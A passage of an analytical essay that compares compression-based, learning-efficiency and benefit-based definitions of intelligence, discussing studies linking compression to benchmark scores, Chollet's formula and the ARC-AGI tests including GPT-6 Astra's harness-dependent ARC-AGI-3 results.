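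Language models improved greatly over the same years, but they are far too big to win the prize. *Know Your Limits* (2025) describes large language models as by far the most effective compressors of language. In Delétang and colleagues' tests, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla compressed enwik9 to about 83 million bytes, well below the prize record. But Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and at two bytes each they take up 140 times as much space as the original file. Its training text also included Wikipedia, so that text probably contained much of the file.

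Counting the size of the program is reasonable if the aim is to find the shortest description of one file. As a test of intelligence, it has the drawback that a model's knowledge of other subjects makes the program larger and so worsens its score. A model's knowledge can save more space than it takes up only if there is enough data to use it on, which for a model of Chinchilla's size means terabytes.

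### Do better compressors get better test scores?

Delétang and colleagues also tested whether language models could compress data unlike the text they had learned from. They gave the models a billion bytes each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech, 2,048 bytes at a time. For comparison, they ran gzip and two specialised programs, PNG for images and FLAC for sound. They also trained some small neural networks on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the model.

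| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small network (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, although it was trained almost entirely on text. The paper's abstract reports even better results for Chinchilla, with images compressed to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. Delétang and colleagues attribute this performance to in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns in its input without further training. The small network compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. Tests on text alone would have shown that Chinchilla was better, but would probably not have shown how much the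 two models differed on images.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether language models that compress text better are also better at answering questions and writing programs. They gathered 31 publicly available models and 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, coding and maths. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of related text, such as Python code for coding and research papers for maths. They chose text from the second half of 2023 to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training. They then calculated how many bits per character each model would need to compress it.

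The models that needed fewer bits had higher average scores, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area. A model's average score could typically have been predicted to within about three percentage points from how well it compressed the text. The overall figure comes from at most 19 models, because the other 12 specialised in code or maths and took only the tests in their own area. Huang and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the maths analysis because their training data had apparently included some of the test questions.

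AI models' scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together, so almost any sensible test of language would probably correlate with the average. The correlation between compression and average benchmark scores is good evidence that compression is a useful stand-in for ability, but it doesn't show that the two are the same.

Huang and colleagues found that the correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the ability being tested, as when they compared maths scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code. Compression therefore seems to reflect particular abilities as well as the general quality of a model, so no single file is likely to measure all of a model's abilities equally well.

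In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding part with newer models and found no clear straight-line relationship. They thought one reason was that the tests covered only Python and one sort of task, so they added other programming languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code. They also gave every model a little extra training on 4,995 examples so that it wouldn't lose marks for laying out its answers wrongly. Their fresh code came from projects started between May and November 2024 on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

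With these changes, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the test score. In a logarithmic relationship like this, equal savings in bits multiply the score by the same factor. If saving a tenth of a bit per character raises a weak model's score from 20% to 25%, it will raise a stronger model's from 40% to 50%. This pattern can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%. But if Xuyang and colleagues are right about the shape of the curve, compression may rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are in ability. The fit was worse for single tasks and for the database language SQL than for the combined score. Xuyang and colleagues concluded that compression was not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability.

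Both studies used base models, which are trained to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. Huang and colleagues explain that this further training teaches a model to predict good answers to requests instead of arbitrary text, so it is no longer a general-purpose compressor. The measure therefore doesn't apply directly to the assistants that most people use. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) accepts the nearly linear result and proposes extending the measure to systems in which a model uses tools and responds to feedback. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) also treats compression as an established way to evaluate models. Neither paper provides a new test of whether compression and ability correlate in the strongest current models.

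### Does every bit deserve the same weight?

One objection to measuring intelligence by compression is that useless details count as much as useful ones. A photograph of a printed page might have a million pixels, each containing two bits of random noise from the camera. The 400 words on the page might contain another 4,000 bits. A system that could read the page perfectly would save at most 0.2% of the file compared with one that couldn't read at all.

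A defender of compression can reply that nobody can predict random noise, so it adds the same two million bits to every good compressor's total. The system that can read still has the smaller total, by the same number of bits as it would without the noise. The same applies to text. *Know Your Limits* points out that a writer can often freely choose what to write next, and no predictor can anticipate that choice completely.

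This reply works for noise but not for patterns that are predictable but unimportant. Wikipedia's files contain a great deal of formatting code, and a program could save thousands of bits by predicting it slightly better while understanding less of the articles. To address this problem, Xuyang and colleagues removed copyright notices, duplicated code and files with syntax errors before measuring anything. That seems sensible, but someone has to decide which data are worth predicting, so the definition depends on a choice much like the choice of tasks or environments in the earlier proposals.

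### Can something be intelligent if it only predicts?

A second objection is that a system can predict well and still fail to use its predictions, like a perfect weather forecaster who goes out without an umbrella. According to Chen, definitions based on prediction explain a lot and are practical to test, but they don't explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit. He would expand the definition to include the ability to benefit from predictions.

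The usual reply is that a good enough predictor needs very little else to act. It can predict the result of each action, and a simple rule can then pick the action with the best result. AIXI works roughly this way, combining Solomonoff's method of prediction with a reward to maximise. A language model doesn't even need that rule. If it can predict what a competent programmer would type next, it can write a program by outputting its predictions.

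Both versions of the reply have gaps. AIXI needs a reward, which prediction doesn't supply. Delétang and colleagues also warn that good compression doesn't guarantee good writing, because small errors accumulate when a model continues from its own output. A system that has only observed the world may also be wrong about the effects of intervening in it. For example, someone who has read a barometer every day for years might predict rain very well, but that record alone wouldn't show that pushing the needle to "fair" doesn't prevent rain.

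In his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future. On this account, a living thing predicts partly in order to survive, and its own actions are among the things it has to predict. Including influence in the definition answers the objection about the weather forecaster fairly well, but it also means that bits per character measures only the predictive part of intelligence.

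*On the Definition of Intelligence*, the July 2025 proposal about generating new examples of a concept, such as new chairs, gives prediction and compression a smaller role. Under its definition, compression is valuable only when it helps a system produce good examples, so a system that relied on an enormous memory could still be intelligent.

### What about data unlike the file?

The Hutter Prize is especially open to the objection that compressing one file doesn't show how a system would handle anything new. Its rules allow entrants to tune a program to enwik9, even if it fails on every other file. An entrant might spend months discovering that exploiting some quirk of Wikipedia's formatting in 2006 saves 10,000 bytes. The winning program would use that discovery but couldn't make another, so much of the intelligence involved would be the entrant's.

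Defenders can point out that an entrant gains nothing by memorising the file, because the program's size counts towards the total. An entrant can win only by finding real regularities, and regularities in a billion bytes of English are likely to appear in other English text too. They need not appear in other kinds of data, as the small network's results on photographs showed.

Huang and colleagues used fresh text, which is a better test of whether a model has learned something that applies beyond its training data. But web pages from late 2023 resemble those from early 2023, so this test only shows how a model handles new examples of a familiar kind.

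Compression can also measure learning if the predictor starts with no training. In online coding, which Delétang and colleagues mention but didn't use because it requires so much computation, the encoder and decoder begin with identical untrained networks. Both networks learn from each piece of data after encoding or decoding it. The total size includes the training program but not the finished network, which the decoder can rebuild. Poor early predictions make the file longer, so its size depends on how efficiently the network learns from data as well as how well it predicts at the end.

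## Intelligence as efficient learning of new skills

Online coding credits a predictor for learning quickly as well as for predicting well. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) goes further and argues that intelligence consists of learning efficiently. In his view, skill at a task reveals little about a system's intelligence unless one also knows how the system acquired the skill.

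### How developers can buy skill

Chollet writes that developers can give a system any amount of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Suppose an engineer works out the solution to an IQ test question and writes it as a program. The program solves the problem, but only the engineer has shown any intelligence. Chollet thinks such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

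Training data can have the same effect. OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Its training had also covered only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, so it couldn't play the full game.

Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so someone who plays well must have learned, probably using abilities that would help them learn other things too. That inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in some other way. This may explain Adams's suspicion that people stop calling a process intelligent once they understand it. On Chollet's account, they stop because they have realised that the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

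### The definition and its formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. He distinguishes the system that learns from the program it produces. For example, a procedure for training neural networks to play games could be intelligent, but each trained network would only have skill.

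His formula is:

I = Avg [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

- Avg is the average over all the tasks in the scope, which is the set of tasks that count.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value that the evaluator places on solving it. Somebody interested in human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that don't matter to people.
- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback from which the system learns, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system loses marks if it sometimes fails to learn the task.
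- GD is generalization difficulty, a number between 0 and 1. It is the fraction of the shortest solution that the system can't get from its initial state or from the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.
- P stands for priors, the fraction of the shortest solution that the system already contains before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information in the training data that is new to the system, divided by the length of the shortest solution.

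Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if positive", but it gives the wrong answer for the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would get it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for surprises takes a longer program, so an intelligent system shouldn't simply choose the shortest one that fits its data. The example only shows that the shortest rule can fail, since if the correct label for −0.1 had been "false", the shortest rule would have succeeded and the longer program would have failed.

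Chollet also compares a fast learner, which has learned enough after ten steps of a curriculum, with a slow learner that needs 100. For example, suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, both learners start with 200 of those bits, and each of ten lessons contains 80 more. The fast learner absorbs each lesson immediately. The slow learner retains nothing from a lesson until the tenth time it hears it, so the teacher must repeat the whole set ten times.

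| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that count as experience | 10 | 100 |
| New relevant information in those steps | 800 bits | 8,000 bits |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience (E) | 0.8 | 8 |
| Score, if GD is 0.5, ω × θ is 1 and both always succeed | 0.5 | 0.061 |

Both learners end up with the same skill, but by the formula the faster one is about eight times as intelligent on this task. The ratio would be ten if neither had started with priors.

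A weakness of the formula is that it counts all the information in a learner's state, even information the learner can't use. If the slow learner had copied every lesson into a notebook without understanding it, the repetitions would have added no new information, so the slow learner would have scored as highly as the fast one.

Nobody can calculate GD, P or E, because they all depend on the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which is a form of Kolmogorov complexity. The evaluator chooses the scope and the task values. In practice, Chollet proposes controlling priors and experience instead of measuring them. A test should use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, state which priors it assumes, and limit the amount of training data. If two systems have similar priors and can learn the same tasks, the one that needs less experience to reach a given level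 of skill is more intelligent. He has no similar method for generalization difficulty, though he suggests that human results might provide an estimate.

### A table that answers everything

Unlike universal intelligence, Chollet's formula doesn't give a high score to an enormous look-up table. For example, a table with the sum of every pair of numbers of up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries. It would contain the correct sum for each of those pairs but none for a pair of eleven-digit numbers, which a child who has learned to carry digits could add.

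Chollet's own version is a table that stores the right response to each situation in its practice data. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. With enough data, such a table could master any video game, but more data would never make it better at generalising. In 2019 he thought deep learning systems were much like this table, although he allowed that later methods might generalise better.

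*In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, an unsigned draft based on evidence as of 2024, imagines an internet with 10 to the power of ten billion tokens of text, instead of about 10 trillion. An N-gram model, which predicts the next token by looking up what followed the same few tokens in its training text, might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and earn a trillion dollars a year if trained on this internet. The draft still calls it "obviously less intelligent than GPT-4", because it couldn't generalise beyond its text. On this view, a system's intelligence is how quickly its skill improves with more data, rather than the level of skill it reaches.

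Chollet's formula leads to the same conclusion about the arithmetic table, giving it a score of zero. If the test contains only sums from the training data, the shortest program that was perfect in training is also perfect in the test, so generalization difficulty and the score are both zero. If the test contains eleven-digit numbers, the table never reaches the required skill, so its score is again zero.

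But the formula also gives zero to a system that starts with a short, general rule for addition, because it has nothing left to learn. Most people would see an important difference between knowing the rule and storing the sums. Chollet would presumably reply that the intelligence lay in whatever produced the rule.

Not everyone would find the draft's verdict obvious, either. Legg and Hutter could call the imaginary N-gram model intelligent, since it succeeds. The model is also impossible to build, because its training text would have far more tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real system has limited memory, so it has to generalise to some extent to be good at many different things. Broad skill is therefore better evidence of intelligence in real machines than the thought experiment suggests.

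### Limited resources, learning and competence

The perfect look-up table isn't intelligent by Wang's definition either. He requires a system to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and the table already contains all the knowledge it needs. Wang argues that his definition explains many features of cognition and gives AI researchers a sound foundation.

Wang and Chollet disagree about computing power. A system that needed a century of computing to learn a game from one example could score very well on Chollet's formula, which counts only information. Chollet does mention computation, time, energy and risk as kinds of efficiency that could be added to the formula. Wang's definition makes coping with limited resources part of being intelligent. His short definition has no scale, although he regards intelligence as a matter of degree.

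Eric Drexler, who has written about nanotechnology and AI, applied a similar distinction to superintelligence. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he separated "general learning" from "universal competence" and suggested that people had misconstrued what intelligence means. In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that standard definitions of superintelligence "conflate learning with competence" and that people have defined it by what adult humans can do.

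A machine can stay competent after it stops learning, as when a company trains a network, stops the training and sells the result. So a forecast based on how quickly a machine learns may not apply to one that is very competent but does not learn quickly.

Language models are harder to classify, because a model can apparently pick up a new task during a conversation, after its training has ended. The unsigned draft dismisses this as quick pattern-matching based on earlier training. Chollet designed his tests to find out whether a system can do more than that.

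### What the ARC tests measure

Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in his 2019 paper. Each task has an average of 3.3 examples, each a pair of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out how the first grid becomes the second and do the same to a new grid. In one task, the answer is the shape that appears most often. In another, the test-taker has to extend a diagonal line until it bounces off a red obstacle. Every square of the answer must be correct, and Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts.

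The tasks assume only what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or acquire very early. It includes small numbers, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a task in English, for example, would disadvantage a machine not trained on English text and a person who didn't speak the language.

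ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as the original but requires several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 for the original.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with short games in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players see a 64-by-64 grid and can use a few keys or click on a square, but nobody tells them the rules or the goal. They have to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what to aim for and plan how to get there. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, keeps 110 of the 135 games private.

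In this version, the number of actions stands in for experience. If *h* is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished a level, and *a* is the number that the machine took, the machine's score for that level is:

(*h* ÷ *a*)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Credit for taking fewer actions than people is capped. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A machine that finished only the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as people, would score 25% of 6/15, or 10%.

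*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

The winner of a 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1 scored about 20%, and for years larger language models barely raised scores. Scores rose sharply only in late 2024, with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reasoned at length before answering. The foundation considers the test a success because it detected a new ability that other benchmarks had missed. In Carnap's terms, this is some evidence that the definition is fruitful, though the claim comes from the people who run the test.

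*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also reports good results from very small systems in 2025. The newest scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | 45% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, winner of the annual competition | 24% |
| August 2025 | ARC-AGI-3 preview | StochasticGoose, winner of the preview competition | 12.58% |
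| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

The preview used only three hidden games, so its score isn't comparable with the later ones.

Astra's two scores differ because they come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each frame of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still access. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

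OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded its models' reasoning after every move, so that they had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Correcting both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize also found that the harness had a large effect in its own tests of Astra. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, even with reasoning set to "none". With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

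TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the harness mattered more than the reasoning. That seems right for Astra, but the headline goes too far. With similar memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Astra also scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol when both used the Standard harness.

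The adapter also differs from a harness designed for particular games. Researchers at Duke University built one such harness, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections that rival developers can't use Astra's adapter. The Standard harness is therefore fairer for comparing models from different companies. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts between moves. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. In Chollet's formula, memory is part of the system that learns, so Astra with its reasoning preserved and Astra with only its notes are in effect different systems. Judging by the 62.7%, Astra seems much less efficient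 when it has to decide for itself what to write down.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even in games the machines solved, but it acknowledges that the best models no longer do.

### Did Astra learn the games or arrive prepared?

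There is some evidence that developers achieved high scores on the first two versions by training models, perhaps unintentionally, on similar tasks. ARC files store colours as numbers, and ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the numbers without naming the test or explaining the code. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. The foundation suspects that models had trained on a great many ARC-like tasks, because a model can generate new tasks, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones millions of times.

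Scale can't explain every good score. Besides the Tiny Recursive Model, a compression-based system called CompressARC scored between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 76,000 parameters. But neither result shows that the system could learn anything very different from ARC puzzles.

Chollet's formula ignores computing, so heavy use of it doesn't invalidate the test by his standard. It matters more to Wang, and in practice to anyone paying for it. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

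A more serious problem is that the official score counts only actions in the game and leaves out Astra's training. Chollet's formula counts whatever Astra had learned before its first game as priors, to the extent that it was relevant. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing, but they would be the same only if people and machines started equally well prepared.

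The designers tried to keep developers from preparing for the private games by making them different from the public ones and from each other. They checked whether one program could solve two games and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. A developer could still train a model on thousands of imitation games, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls domain-specific overfitting. In its account of Astra's results, ARC Prize doesn't say how much such training the model had.

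Astra is very unlikely to have looked up stored solutions, since the games were private and it had to discover how each one worked. Its scores are good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar puzzle games quickly, but much weaker evidence about learning in general, because a model could have become good at learning puzzle games by practising on many of them. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

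Chollet's 2019 paper suggests a test in which an AI trained on one game would have to learn several related games that its developers had never seen. Its score would depend on how much experience it needed. An AI trained on Dota 2, for example, might have to learn League of Legends. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes changing ARC tasks in controlled ways to see whether a system's behaviour changes when the problem's structure does.

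ARC Prize plans to keep replacing its tests to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the definition difficult to test. If a harder benchmark follows every solved one, no result can show that machines have matched human learning efficiency, unless somebody specifies in advance which tasks would be enough.

### Is the measure too human-centred?

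Chollet openly uses people as the standard. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on the surface of Venus, and human minds are similarly good at only some kinds of problem. For example, people can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points by eye, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. He concludes that intelligence is always relative to some scope of tasks, and that researchers can currently assess it only within the scope of human tasks.

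Chollet's formula still meets Wang's requirement that a definition leave room for non-human intelligence, since it works with any scope and any values. In principle, researchers could use it to measure how efficiently octopuses learn tasks that matter to octopuses. The ARC tests, however, are human-centred, so a score on them is weak evidence of how a machine would learn something outside human experience.

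The unsigned draft objects to treating human intelligence as specialised at all, noting that people learned programming and discovered relativity, although neither was any use to their distant ancestors. Chollet also finds it remarkable how far human abilities extend beyond the conditions in which they evolved. He disagrees with the draft mostly about whether "general" should mean general by human standards or in some absolute sense, which is also what LeCun and Hassabis mostly disagreed about.

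A more practical difficulty is that people and machines may not take the same test. Human players see a coloured picture, while models receive each frame as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. The foundation disagrees, because Claude Opus 4.6 could read the frames well enough to score 97.1% with the Duke harness. That score is fairly good evidence that the text format doesn't make the games impossible, but models might still need fewer actions if they saw the grid as people do.

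Chollet also admits that psychologists aren't sure which knowledge is innate, and that ARC may not capture it correctly. ARC-AGI-3's human players were members of the public in San Francisco, and most of them had presumably used computers and played games before. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, but they couldn't remove players' habits, such as pressing each key to see what moves. The human baseline therefore also includes some skill gained from earlier practice.

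## Intelligence as turning raw data into benefit efficiently

Under Chollet's formula, a system scores higher if it learns quickly, but the evaluator decides which skills are worth learning. A related proposal includes worth in the definition itself, defining intelligence as the efficient distillation of raw data into beneficial results. On this view, an intelligent system picks out the little that matters in its observations, does something useful with it, and needs few observations to do so.

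The proposal's wording resembles how governments describe intelligence work. The FBI's *Intelligence Defined* describes agencies that turn raw data into "a finished intelligence product" for decision-makers. In the government sense, intelligence is the finished report, whereas the proposal is about the ability to produce one.

The way people describe each other gives some support to the part about efficiency. *Data Efficiency Theory of Intelligence* observes that people call a student gifted for needing fewer lessons and someone sharp for using a fact they heard only once. "Experienced" and "expert" are also compliments, but they don't suggest general intelligence. However, "gifted" and "sharp" fit Chollet's definition just as well, since a gifted student may be learning something useless.

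### An umbrella and a formula

Suppose it rains on half of all days, carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of nuisance, and getting wet causes 4. Never carrying an umbrella causes an average of 2 units a day. Always carrying one causes 1 unit a day, which is the best policy for anyone who can't tell when it will rain. Someone who knows a perfectly reliable cue, such as a certain kind of dark cloud in the morning, carries the umbrella only on rainy days and averages 0.5 units a day. The cue is therefore worth 0.5 units a day.

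Three people start out carrying an umbrella every day. A fast learner notices the cue for rain after 10 days and a slow learner after 1,000. A cloud-watcher learns to predict the shapes of clouds very well but never connects them with rain, and so keeps carrying the umbrella every day.

A simple formula for the proposal is:

I = (V₁ − V₀) ÷ D

- V₀ is the expected value of the learner's decisions before it sees the data. Costs count as negative, so here it is −1 a day.
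- V₁ is the expected value of its decisions afterwards, which is −0.5 a day for anyone who has found the cue.
- D is the amount of data it used, counted here in days.

The fast learner scores 0.5 ÷ 10, or 0.05, the slow learner scores 0.0005, and the cloud-watcher scores zero. Using the expected value keeps luck out of the score. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to take an umbrella might stay dry for a week, but will lose 1.5 a day on average.

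The formula and measures of prediction can also give different results when somebody does predict the rain. If a cue is right only 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance of rain when it points to a dry day. Leaving the umbrella at home then brings an average loss of 1.2, compared with a loss of 1 for carrying it, so a sensible person carries it anyway and the cue is worth nothing. The cue would still improve the score on a compression test, because it reduces the average surprisal from 1 bit a day to about 0.88. A cue that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.1 a day, a fifth as much as the perfect one.

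### What counts as raw data?

Counting data in days ignores how much data each learner receives per day. If the fast learner sees one photograph of the sky each morning, with a million pixels of 24 bits each, it receives 240 million bits in ten days. If the slow learner receives 20 yes-or-no readings a day from a weather station, it receives only 20,000 bits in 1,000 days. Measured in bits, the slow learner is 12,000 times as data-efficient. But its data were hardly raw, because whoever chose the 20 readings had already done much of the work of extracting useful information.

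The fast learner probably relied on prior knowledge too. A sign that is unrelated to rain but appears on half of all days has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the weather ten days in a row. Someone who considered 1,000 such signs should expect about one to match by chance. To identify the real cue after ten days, the fast learner must have started with a much shorter list. The formula leaves out whatever shortened that list, whether it was school or evolution (if evolution counts as data), while Chollet's formula includes a term for priors.

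### What should a learner keep?

Unlike lossless compression, which keeps everything, distillation keeps only what could change a decision. In the umbrella problem, that is one bit out of each morning's 24 million. This answers the objection that compression gives trivial patterns as much credit as important ones, because a better prediction of Wikipedia's formatting codes earns no credit unless it helps somebody.

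But nobody knows in advance which decisions they will face. If the cloud-watcher takes up gliding, knowing how clouds develop will become valuable, because some clouds mark rising air. The fast learner, who kept only the cue for rain, will have to start again. A fair test would therefore average over many decisions, and somebody would have to choose them, as with the tasks or environments in the earlier proposals.

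A system can also discard the wrong information. *Data Efficiency Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of translation programs that leave out important details of the original to produce a fluent sentence. A reader who doesn't know the original language may not notice that anything is missing.

### Efficient per unit of what?

The proposal doesn't specify whether efficiency means using little data, computation, energy or time, and the choice can change which of two systems counts as more intelligent. A computer that reads 1,000 days of weather records in a second needs a hundred times as much data as the fast learner but far less time. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 took fewer actions than people typically need, but cost about 26 times as much per game as the human players' basic pay.

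Dividing by the amount of data also favors learners who stop early. Someone who finds the 80% cue on the first day scores 0.1, twice the score of the fast learner with the perfect cue. But over a year, the 80% cue saves about 36 and the perfect cue about 178.

One fix is to add up the benefit over a fixed period, including the time spent learning. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the fast learner saves 4,995 and the slow learner 4,500, which makes the fast learner 11% better rather than 100 times better. Over 1,000 days, the fast learner saves 495 and the slow learner nothing. The comparison therefore depends on the period the evaluator chooses, a choice Legg and Hutter tried to avoid by limiting an agent's total reward.

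The score also depends on the size of the stakes. If carrying an umbrella and getting wet were both ten times as bad, everyone's score would rise tenfold, though nobody would have learned any faster. A currency trader would look far more intelligent than a gardener who learned equally quickly when to expect frost. The formula is therefore only useful for comparing learners who face the same decisions with the same stakes.

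### Chen's combination of prediction and gain

Joseph Chen proposed a close relative of this definition in January 2026. His Extended Predictive Hypothesis defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He arrived at it by judging six existing definitions against Carnap's four criteria. He gives his verdicts in words rather than numbers:

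| Definition | Similarity to ordinary use | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test scores | Too narrow, since infants and animals can't take the tests | Generally good | High for people, doubtful for AI | Poor, because of the many subtests and weights |
| Solving complex problems | Mixed, since a specialist can score well | Poor, because "complex" is vague | Weak for very capable systems | Excellent |
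| Maximising reward | Poor, since it can favour greed over patience | Weak, because "reward" differs between people and machines | Good within AI, poor for comparing AI with people | Among the best |
| Adapting to environments | Too broad, since it could include viruses | Good | Limited, since nobody can test every environment | Very good |
| Learning efficiently | Poor, since children would outrank adults | Weak, because "learning" differs between people and machines | Satisfactory | Poor, because it needs more assumptions |
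| Predicting | Its main weakness, since it leaves out action | Weak, because "prediction" differs between people and machines | High | Excellent |

Chen's argument is hardest to follow on learning efficiency. He treats the definition as assuming unlimited data and a constant rate of learning, and asks how to compare a student who quickly reaches 90% and then slows down with one who starts slowly but finishes faster. Chollet's formula gives a learner a lower score the more data it needs, and requires the evaluator to set a target skill level. The first student scores higher if the target is 90%, but the second may score higher if it is 99%. The result therefore depends on the target, but the formula doesn't require a constant rate of learning.

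Chen's criticism of prediction is more convincing. He points out that someone can forecast rain correctly and still go out without an umbrella. He also discusses the "dark room problem", in which a creature that only wanted to avoid surprises could shut itself in a dark, silent room, where its predictions would nearly always be right but would not help it.

Chen calls the missing ability "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. In one of his examples, two people predict a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out at harvest time. Their predictions are equally good, but he considers the second person more intelligent because she thought of a better way to use hers.

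The same example shows a problem with this definition, because reserving the presses also takes money. Chen objects to defining intelligence as problem-solving because a person inside a powerful robot would solve more problems without being any more intelligent. The robot would also let that person benefit from more predictions, so the objection applies to Chen's definition too. McCarthy's definition avoided this by counting only the computational part of achieving goals. Chen's answer is to test people and machines in simulated worlds that give them the same information and physical abilities. To test a laundry robot, for example, an examiner could ask when it expects rain and then measure how wet the clothes are at the end.

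That test produces two results, one for prediction and one for gain, and Chen has no formula for combining them. He also says that someone who thinks of many possible actions can be highly intelligent even if their predictions are inaccurate, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires accurate predictions. Unlike the distillation proposal, his definition doesn't divide by anything, so the fast and slow learners count as equally intelligent once they both know the cue, unless the examiner also tests how quickly they learn.

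Chen admits that his definition is less simple than its rivals and that benefit is partly subjective. When an animal licks a wound, an observer who thinks licking helps the wound heal will call the behaviour intelligent, while one who expects an infection will not. He accepts this subjectivity because everyday judgements of intelligence also depend on beliefs and desires.

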